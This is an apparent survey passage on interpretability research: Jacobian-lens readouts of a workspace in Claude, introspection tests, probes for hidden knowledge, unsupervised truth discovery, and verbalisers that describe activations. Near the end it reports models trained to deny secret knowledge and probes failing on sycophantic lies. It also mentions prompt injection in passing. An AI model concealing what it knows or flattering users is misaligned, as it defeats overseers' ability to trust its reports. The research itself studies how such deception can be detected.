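Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four tasks in essentially every trial and had little effect on the other two. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all six tasks. A word's presence in the readout therefore does not prove that the model is using it for the task.

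Claude needs to know that the passage is in Spanish to continue it, but it can continue it correctly while reporting that the language is French. Whether Claude can access a fact therefore depends on what it is using the fact for. Elga and Rayo's access table would give each task its own row. We can't conclude from a wrong self-report that a model lacks the information, or from skilled performance that it can report the information it relies on.

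The experiment shows that continuing the passage doesn't depend on the representation the model uses for its report. But there may be no single stored item, "this is Spanish", that feeds both tasks. The swap affected only the question, so the passage still contained Spanish words, and the model could have taken the language of its continuation directly from them.

Even two deliberate uses of a concept can depend to different degrees on the same pattern inside a model. Following a suggestion from Dehaene and Naccache, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude was asked for a different country, it failed to avoid France about five times as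 often. Removing the pattern from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

### What the model can do with the workspace suppressed

To test more generally what depends on these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest at every position across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the patterns for words the model was already likely to produce next, to disrupt its reasoning rather than its output. They then tested the modified model on a range of tasks and compared it with the smaller Haiku 4.5, which they left unmodified.

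| Little affected by the heaviest removal | Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Open trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Two-step questions, which fell to near zero |

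The model also became much worse at decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. It still wrote fluently, and its predictions for ordinary text mostly stayed the same. Where they changed, the model had usually lost something it had inferred from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, and predicted a more generic continuation.

The split between multiple-choice and open questions resembles the gap between recognising a word and producing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the workspace. The drop on open trivia suggests that this is true of choosing an answer from a list but less true of producing one.

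Sonnet 4.5 also depended less on the workspace when it wrote out its steps. It kept much more of its ability to solve maths word problems that way than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to carry in its activations.

Some of the losses in the table may be due partly to less coherent writing rather than worse reasoning. In a related experiment with open-ended answers, removing more patterns or working in later layers made the answers less coherent. Long answers, such as sonnets, have more room to become incoherent than one-word answers.

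### How much fits in

The workspace is small by several measures. It occupies the middle and later layers, from a little over a third of the way through the network to shortly before the output. At a typical position in those layers, about 25 word patterns are active above chance, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Variance measures how much the activations differ from one another, not the workspace's share of the network or of its information.

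Also, 25 patterns can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of those read so far at any position, and one or two in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens soon showed nearly all 80, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. The patterns together represented the category. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

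### Experiments on introspection

A report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 does not meet this standard. Researchers usually test for introspection by planting a known state in the model. They add the pattern for a word to the model's activations, tell the model they may have injected a thought, and ask what it detects.

In Gurnee and colleagues' version, injecting "lightning" while the model read the question led it to report a thought about lightning. They tried 100 words, and the model named the injected one in most trials. "Lightning" came up only at the point in the reply where the model had to name the thought, so the injection did not simply make it say the word. With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" at a comma in the question, which suggests that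 the model did not invent the answer when it replied.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that carry such content from the question to the answer. In the workspace layers, they picked out the 1 per cent of attention heads (the units that move information between positions) that copied word patterns most strongly and faithfully. Switching these off cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower it.

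This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on its activations. But the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, including the claim that it had detected a thought. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can name an injected thought, not whether it can notice one.

It is harder to establish that a model notices an injected thought. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected one. Injections made the model more inclined to answer "Yes", but equally so when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater, so the whole effect was a general shift towards "Yes". Hahami and colleagues point out that much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may not have this problem.

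One way to avoid a bias towards "Yes" is to ask the model where the change is. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers changed the activations at one of ten positions, or at none, and asked the model which position, if any, had been changed. The text was the same every time, so the model could not work out the answer by reading it. Models could sometimes name the position. Attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any change, while heads in a later layer helped select the position. The researchers could suppress the report by interfering with the middle heads, even when the later heads were supplying the location, so the network then contained information about the change that its answer didn't reflect.

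Spontaneous signs of self-monitoring are weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the lens anyway, and the word "damn" also appeared in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent in the same model before it was trained as an assistant. When the model was told to think about the concept, "damn" never appeared. The researchers warn that the word may be a response to the instruction itself rather than to the failure to follow it.

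Claude's descriptions of its own experience also depend on the workspace. When the strongest patterns there were removed, its accounts of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of an imagined person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The patterns seem to support writing about anyone's experience, so this dependence doesn't show that Claude is introspecting.

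Overall, the evidence supports a narrow ability. Large models can often name a word planted in the right form, and some can locate a disturbance. This is far less than explaining how they reached an answer, and models could not even distinguish words they had temporarily failed to produce from words they didn't know.

### Replication and criticism

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache, the most enthusiastic of the commentators, distinguish global availability, the use of information for many purposes, from self-monitoring, which includes detecting one's own errors and knowing what one doesn't know. They think Claude has global availability and shows preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

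Dehaene and Naccache had also objected that nobody had shown information entering the model's workspace in an abrupt, all-or-nothing way, as it does in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues responded with sentences in which one word was a numerical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the start of the workspace they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity, though they say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. They also list remaining differences, including that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and no activity of its own between inputs.

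In their commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, split the claim into three of increasing strength. They find strong evidence that some representations in Claude are available for report and flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and shared effects on the rest of the network. For example, arithmetic and creative writing might use separate sets of accessible representations that hardly affect each other. A workspace in the full sense of the theory would also have to connect specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found any.

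Butlin and colleagues add that the broad influence of the word patterns may partly reflect how the lens selects them. It selects patterns with large effects on later output, and such patterns could be influential for many separate reasons. The weakest of the three claims matters most for questions of access and is also the best supported. A model can have accessible and inaccessible representations without a unified workspace.

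Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the results with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. As Nanda reports, the results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
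| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. The two-step result matters more because it suggests a simpler explanation. If the pattern for "Paris" is roughly the pattern for "France" plus one for "capital city", a model could reach "Paris" by adding the two, without using "France" as a middle step. Nanda thinks the timing of the swaps rules this out in Claude, but the questions used on Qwen may have been too easy to show whether it happens there.

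Nanda nevertheless finds the central claim convincing and expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses. He also expects many false positives, so a readout needs confirmation from another method. The lens takes fairly little compute. On a model with 397 billion parameters, fitting it to four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end processors, and ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. Once the lens is fitted, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

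Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has patterns only for single tokens, so the idea of a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words, and some concepts may have no suitable token. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense to people, and the researchers can't predict which tasks will use the workspace. Failing to find a concept with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model can't report it.

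### Bringing information into the workspace on demand

Information that a model normally uses but doesn't report can enter the workspace if the task requires it. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track each line's length to break it in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on eleven passages. While Claude was only continuing the text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break.

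When they asked for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions in one of the passages, and Claude answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, Claude answered "F", which the swap changed to "S". That answer contained no number, but the model needed one to find the letter, and the lens showed numbers at even more positions than before.

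Grammar gave similar results. Claude can continue a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens. When the passage followed a question about when its events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading. Each position in a transformer can draw only on earlier ones, so a question placed after the passage can't change how the model processed it, although the model may still be able to retrieve what it needs to answer.

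Evidence also suggests that retrieval has limits. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models store a person's name and traits in one format while the text is about that person and in another format afterwards. Explicit questions could retrieve only information in the format for the current person. Researchers still don't know what causes information to enter the workspace.

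Models that process images let researchers study the same thing with information that arrives without words. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) adapted the lens to these vision-language models. The researchers used 100 questions about photographs and read the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B just before it answered. In one example, about a skateboarding move, the correct word, "grind", ranked ninth when the model saw only the question and a blank image, and first when it saw the photograph or a sentence that named the move. Across all the questions, a sentence naming the answer generally made the correct word easier to read from the activations than a photograph did.

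A single word often captured only part of what the model represented. For a Canadian flag, the ten highest-ranked words included "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese name of the country. "Maple" ranked only 116th, but it was among the five words that contributed most to reconstructing the activation. Huang and Wang then replaced whole sets of related patterns instead of swapping two words, which generally changed the model's answers more effectively. Some of the swaps in Claude may have failed because they, too, replaced only part of what the model represented.

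Huang and Wang also followed a model through its training on images. Concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to reliably select the ones a question called for. Representing a concept in readable form and selecting it on request thus seem to be separate abilities, and further training can add the second.

All of these examples concern a property of the input, such as a length, a tense or an object. The method behind an answer may be harder to bring into the workspace. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, so the results of the steps entered the workspace. But the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59 are procedures, and no single token names them. Dehaene and Naccache compare the model's wrong account of them to the false reasons that people sincerely give for their choices. They suspect that Claude's workspace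 has the same limit, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. The two arithmetic examples also come from different generations of Claude, and a newer model might describe its addition better.

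## Testing whether the activations contain the answer

A model that never gives the right answer may still compute it, because its activations can carry information that hardly affects its output. Someone with access to the activations can look for that information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from them. Unlike the Jacobian lens, which shows only single words, a probe can be trained on any property that has labelled examples, including whether an answer is correct.

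### How to train a probe

Suppose an examiner wants to find out whether a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The examiner collects questions with answers of both kinds, labels each answer, runs the model on each question and answer together, and records the activations at one layer. For Llama 3 8B, that gives 4,096 numbers per answer. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct:

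p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the offset, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

The examiner then tests the probe on facts that can't be inferred from its training examples, since otherwise it could score well by memorising those examples. The examiner also checks how well the model's output probabilities separate right from wrong answers. If they do so as well as the probe does, the probe hasn't revealed any hidden knowledge.

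### Right answers that the model never produces

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used this method to measure hidden knowledge in three open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers asked each model about 1,700 questions of the four kinds later used in *Thinking to Recall*, such as whom a person married. For each question they collected the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, plus 1,000 randomly sampled answers. The reference answer was missing from these for 64 per cent of questions, so they added it. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand.

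They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given any method of scoring answers, they form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all correct–incorrect pairs

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs:

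| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | almost 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

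When answers were scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scored above three of the wrong candidates and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. When the researchers instead showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, "Volvo Buses" scored above three wrong candidates and "Volvo" above two, so K was 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also tied with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, so its K was 1. It gave even the best answer a probability below one half, but K depends only on the order of the scores.

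Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions. They removed any that also appeared in the test, and made sure that a training question about one spouse didn't reveal the answer to a test question about the other. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Without this restriction, most of the right answers would have come from familiar questions and most of the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, and the probe might have learned to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers.

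The probe had a higher average K than any of three scores based on the outputs, for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent. With a gap of that size, the probe would rank 70 per cent of the pairs correctly if the best output score ranked 50 per cent correctly. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, which was much better at judging answers than at producing them.

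For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In 9 per cent of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Luck is unlikely to explain this. The marriage questions, for example, averaged over 200 different candidates each, so a random ranking would almost never put the right one first. The probe also cannot have simply copied the model's probability of writing each answer, which was tiny for these reference answers. The figure was 7.2 per cent under a stricter count, which required that no sample be correct in any wording and that the reference answer have a probability below 1 per cent.

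These results count against the view that enough samples will bring out whatever a model knows. A thousand misses in a row still allow a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, so some of these answers might turn up in several thousand attempts. But someone would then have to pick them out. Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a single answer:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
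|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the samples | 22.3% |
| Sample that the probe ranks first | 23.7% |
| Probe's first choice, with the reference answer always among the candidates | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The samples contained a right answer for 44 per cent of the questions, but the probe chose one in only about half of them. The rise from 23.7 to 32.0 per cent comes from questions where the probe would have chosen the right answer if the model had ever produced it.

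Sampling and judging so many answers takes a lot of compute, so the experiment used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Frontier models store far more facts, and we can't infer the size of their gap from these figures. The three models also had to answer immediately, and they might have found some of the missing answers if they had been able to think first.

### How much the outputs already show

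Gekhman and colleagues tried only three ways of reading the outputs, so a better one could shrink the gap they found. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case where such a gap nearly closes. They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. The model answered "YES" every time, and half the conclusions did follow, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent.

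A probe on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the model's own preference for "YES" over "NO", which anyone with access to the output probabilities can compute, reached 0.89. This preference was weaker for invalid conclusions, but the model still answered "YES" to all of them. Moving the cut-off between "YES" and "NO" by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81 per cent, and four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the preference's.

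A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares the scores of answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change K. One of the three output scores was also essentially the same yes-or-no preference, and the probe still beat it. The two experiments used different tasks, and a model's outputs may reflect more of what it has worked out from premises than of the obscure facts it has stored about spouses and buses.

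Another result from Villuri and colleagues raises a more serious doubt about *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the text features reached an AUC of 0.95 and the probe 0.82. Most of the models' wrong answers were fragments, so they were easy to spot from the text alone. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which can contain fewer such clues. But the reference answers were always proper names, and some of the sampled answers may not have been. The probe could have used this difference, and comparing it with output probabilities doesn't rule that out.

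### Numbers the model does not write

Probes can estimate quantities as well as classify answers. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number Llama wrote with an estimate from a linear model trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. For US counties, they tested the linear model only on states excluded from its training data.

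For population, the written answers were at least as good as the linear model's, and often exactly right for large counties. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the written answers clustered on a few values, and the linear model ranked the counties much more accurately. For the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, the linear model's rank correlation with the true figures was on average 16 percentage points higher than the written answers' across the statistics on counties and listed companies. With 50 labelled examples, the linear model did better than the written answers on nearly every statistic. A reasoning model that used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for its ordinary counterpart, still did worse than the linear model on most statistics.

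The language model may never have stored the mortgage figure for a given county. Its activations may instead reflect the county's income, region and industries, and the linear model then learns from the labelled examples how these relate to overdue mortgages. Some of the knowledge would then come from the examiner's examples. Buckmann and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate the two contributions. They hid some figures in their tables and estimated them from the remaining columns, with and without the activations. For US counties, adding the activations reduced the error by 14 per cent, so the language model supplied information that the other columns lacked.

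When the researchers trained a small neural network only on other statistics, it usually did worse than the model's written answers. When they added the written answers for the missing statistic as rough labels, the network beat those answers by 7 points on average. An examiner can thus sometimes improve on a model's written answers about a statistic without knowing any true figures for it.

### Visual information that the answers do not reflect

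A vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into lists of numbers and a language model that processes these together with the question. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models' answers with answers read directly from their encoders. One of the six tasks marks a point in one picture and asks which of four points in another picture corresponds to it. The encoders had the information needed for such tasks, but the models often answered at near chance level.

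Fu and colleagues checked whether the visual information was lost on its way through the language model, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the readout from the encoder. Optimising the prompts helped only a little. Training the language model further helped most, more than training the encoder or the part that connects the two. The obstacle was therefore mostly in how the language model used the visual information.

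*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that this may be because the models translate the picture into words and then compare the words. They did much better on named shapes and objects than on unnamed ones, although probes found enough information in both cases. The explanation fits the evidence that a language model's reports draw on representations tied to words.

Results vary by task and model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to divide an image into its parts built up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that the language model could largely make up for visual features that the researchers had deliberately weakened.

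### When the probe learns the answer itself

A powerful probe could learn the whole task from its own labelled examples, just as the algorithm can add 36 and 59 without using the model. We would then learn little about the model from a high score.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a task that the activations can't help with. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. Since nothing about the language determines these labels, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

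| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large one learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and made memorising harder. Training on fewer sentences also helped with this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

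Limiting a probe's size also limits what it can detect. A linear probe misses anything the model stores in a more complicated form, as with the staircase lamp and its two switches. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) draws the same distinction between undetected and missing information for probes that scored no better than ones trained on shuffled labels.

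Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorising and hardly resemble language, because a word like "love" always has the same label in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained network. The control score thus depends on the activations as well as the probe, because some activations make it easier to identify each word.

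Newer controls keep more of the real task's structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly. Activations from late in the reasoning might help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising their position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they were using more than position.

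Random labels can't reveal a different problem, which is that the input may give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict:

share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling 0.9, a probe that scores 0.6 has recovered a quarter of what there was to find. If the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling 0.7, the same score means it has recovered five-sixths. In one of Garg's experiments, small networks had to combine the results of several studies. When the kind of data changed, the share recovered stayed about the same, at 78 per cent before and 82 per cent after. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the floor also rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47.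 The drop in score alone could suggest that the networks had stopped representing the quantity. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including geography and truth. Some held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

### When the model does not use what the probe reads

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. As with the Jacobian lens, researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses it. One way is to remove exactly what the probe reads:

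h′ = h − ((w · h) ÷ (w · w)) w

After this step w · h′ is 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input, while everything at right angles to w stays the same. The researchers then let the model continue from h′. If its answers get worse in the way they predicted, the model was using the information. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, so they often train a new probe on what remains and repeat the removal. They can also swap in values that stand for something else, as in the spider and ant experiment.

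If a model never gives the answer that the probe ranks highest, it is unsurprisingly not using that information to answer. But to count as implicit knowledge, the information must still affect the model's behaviour somehow. Otherwise, it is only a trace that an outsider can use. *Inside-Out* used its probe to rank answers from outside the model and did not test whether the model relies on the same signal. The paper therefore shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that this information affects what the model does.

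There is some evidence that models can use information in an image that they would otherwise leave unused. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used the attention in a model's deep layers to find the region of an image that contained the evidence for the answer, then highlighted that region by masking. This improved accuracy in several families of vision-language models without additional training.

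### Searching for truth without labels

All of these probes need labelled examples, which are hard to get for questions that nobody can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activations for both versions. From each they subtracted the average for all versions with the same ending, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then looked for a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, behave as probabilities of truth should. Training minimised this penalty:

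(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is 0 if the probe gives one of the versions a probability of 0, so it penalizes the probe for giving both a probability of 0.5. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method answered 71.2 per cent correctly. The models' own outputs, with the cut-off adjusted, reached 67.2 per cent, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the unsupervised probe stayed accurate. For a time this seemed to be a way to read what a model knows, whatever its outputs. The penalty doesn't determine which end of the probe's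 scale means "true", so for the evaluation Burns and colleagues took whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the penalty doesn't single out truth, because a probe can minimize it by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks. For example, the probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question contains the letter z, and the reverse if not. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the penalty is 0, the lowest possible value. The property the search finds therefore depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

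Experiments confirmed this. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised methods then no longer did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the resulting probes detected the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. The activations still contained information about the review, but it was less prominent. The researchers expect future methods will also fail to distinguish what a model knows from what it represents someone else as believing.

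Later methods have not solved the problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for labels that fit together well according to the model. The method did no better than guessing when the desired concept was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a range of such methods, and also probes trained on easy questions and used on hard ones. The tests added features more prominent than truth, used training data with very few wrong examples, or mixed in political opinions that have no correct answer. No method performed reliably under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. Real questions beyond human knowledge are likely to have all three difficulties.

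Training probes on labelled statements doesn't guarantee a general truth detector either. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they got almost every negated statement wrong, and they handled both kinds only in the middle layers. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on the altered versions. The lower the probability the model assigned to the text, the harder it was to separate true statements from false ones. The model's own true-or-false judgements deteriorated faster than the probes' did, so the activations kept some information that the outputs had lost.

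Probes may have to be trained on examples of deception to detect it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of truth worked on most other kinds but failed on sycophantic lies, where a model says what its user wants to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on sycophantic lies too. The activations therefore contained a general signal, but the examiner needed examples of such lies to find it.

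## Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests for a single property, which the examiner has to choose before training it. If nobody suspects that a model has guessed its user's native language, nobody will train a probe to look for the guess. The Jacobian lens doesn't require the examiner to choose a property in advance, but it shows only single words. A verbaliser is a language model that researchers have trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. An examiner can ask it about anything, or just read what it writes. But because a verbaliser is itself a language model, it can make things up in its descriptions.

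### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers that answer questions. An oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model that the examiner wants to read. The examiner runs the target on a text, records activations from one of its middle layers, and inserts them into the oracle's prompt together with a question in ordinary English. A placeholder token in the prompt marks the position of each activation. Early in the network, the program adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

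h′ = h + ‖h‖ · (v ÷ ‖v‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. This lets the same oracle read activations whose lengths vary a lot from layer to layer.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the instruction. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, which has about 600,000 examples, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after those whose activations were recorded. This third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make examples from any text.

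Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on copies of the target model that had been retrained on new facts. In one test, the new facts came from biographies of 100 invented people. The researchers gave the retrained model only a person's name and asked the oracle for a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. The oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time for three open models, compared with 5 per cent for a copy without this training, and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts appeared neither in the text nor in the oracle's training, so the extra right answers must have come from the activations. However, the retrained open models got over 80 per cent right when asked directly.

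### Models that deny what they know

Asking a model what it knows doesn't work if the model denies knowing it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a benchmark for this situation. They trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The fact was a secret word that the model gave hints about, a coded instruction that it followed, or the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to work out the secret using one method at a time.

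Methods that used only text, such as having the model continue text that someone else had begun, did best, revealing the secret more than 90 per cent of the time for two of the three kinds of model. Reading the activations also helped the auditor, but less. Almost no method worked when the auditor asked for the secret word directly. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case the secret can't be read from the activations.

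Activation oracles did better than earlier ways of reading activations on all three kinds, and at least as well as questioning on two. They found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier reading method. But the figure depends heavily on the test. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) found that the same released oracle scored 80 per cent on the same secret-word models. They asked the models for a hint, which a model must use the word to produce, instead of for the word itself, and they accepted closely related guesses, such as "music" for "song".

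### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know, but nobody knows the answers for most of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for training a verbaliser without known answers. The verbaliser receives one activation and no question, and writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. If the result is close to the original, the paragraphs must have contained a lot of information about it.

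Both models begin as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance between original and reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report this as the share of variance explained:

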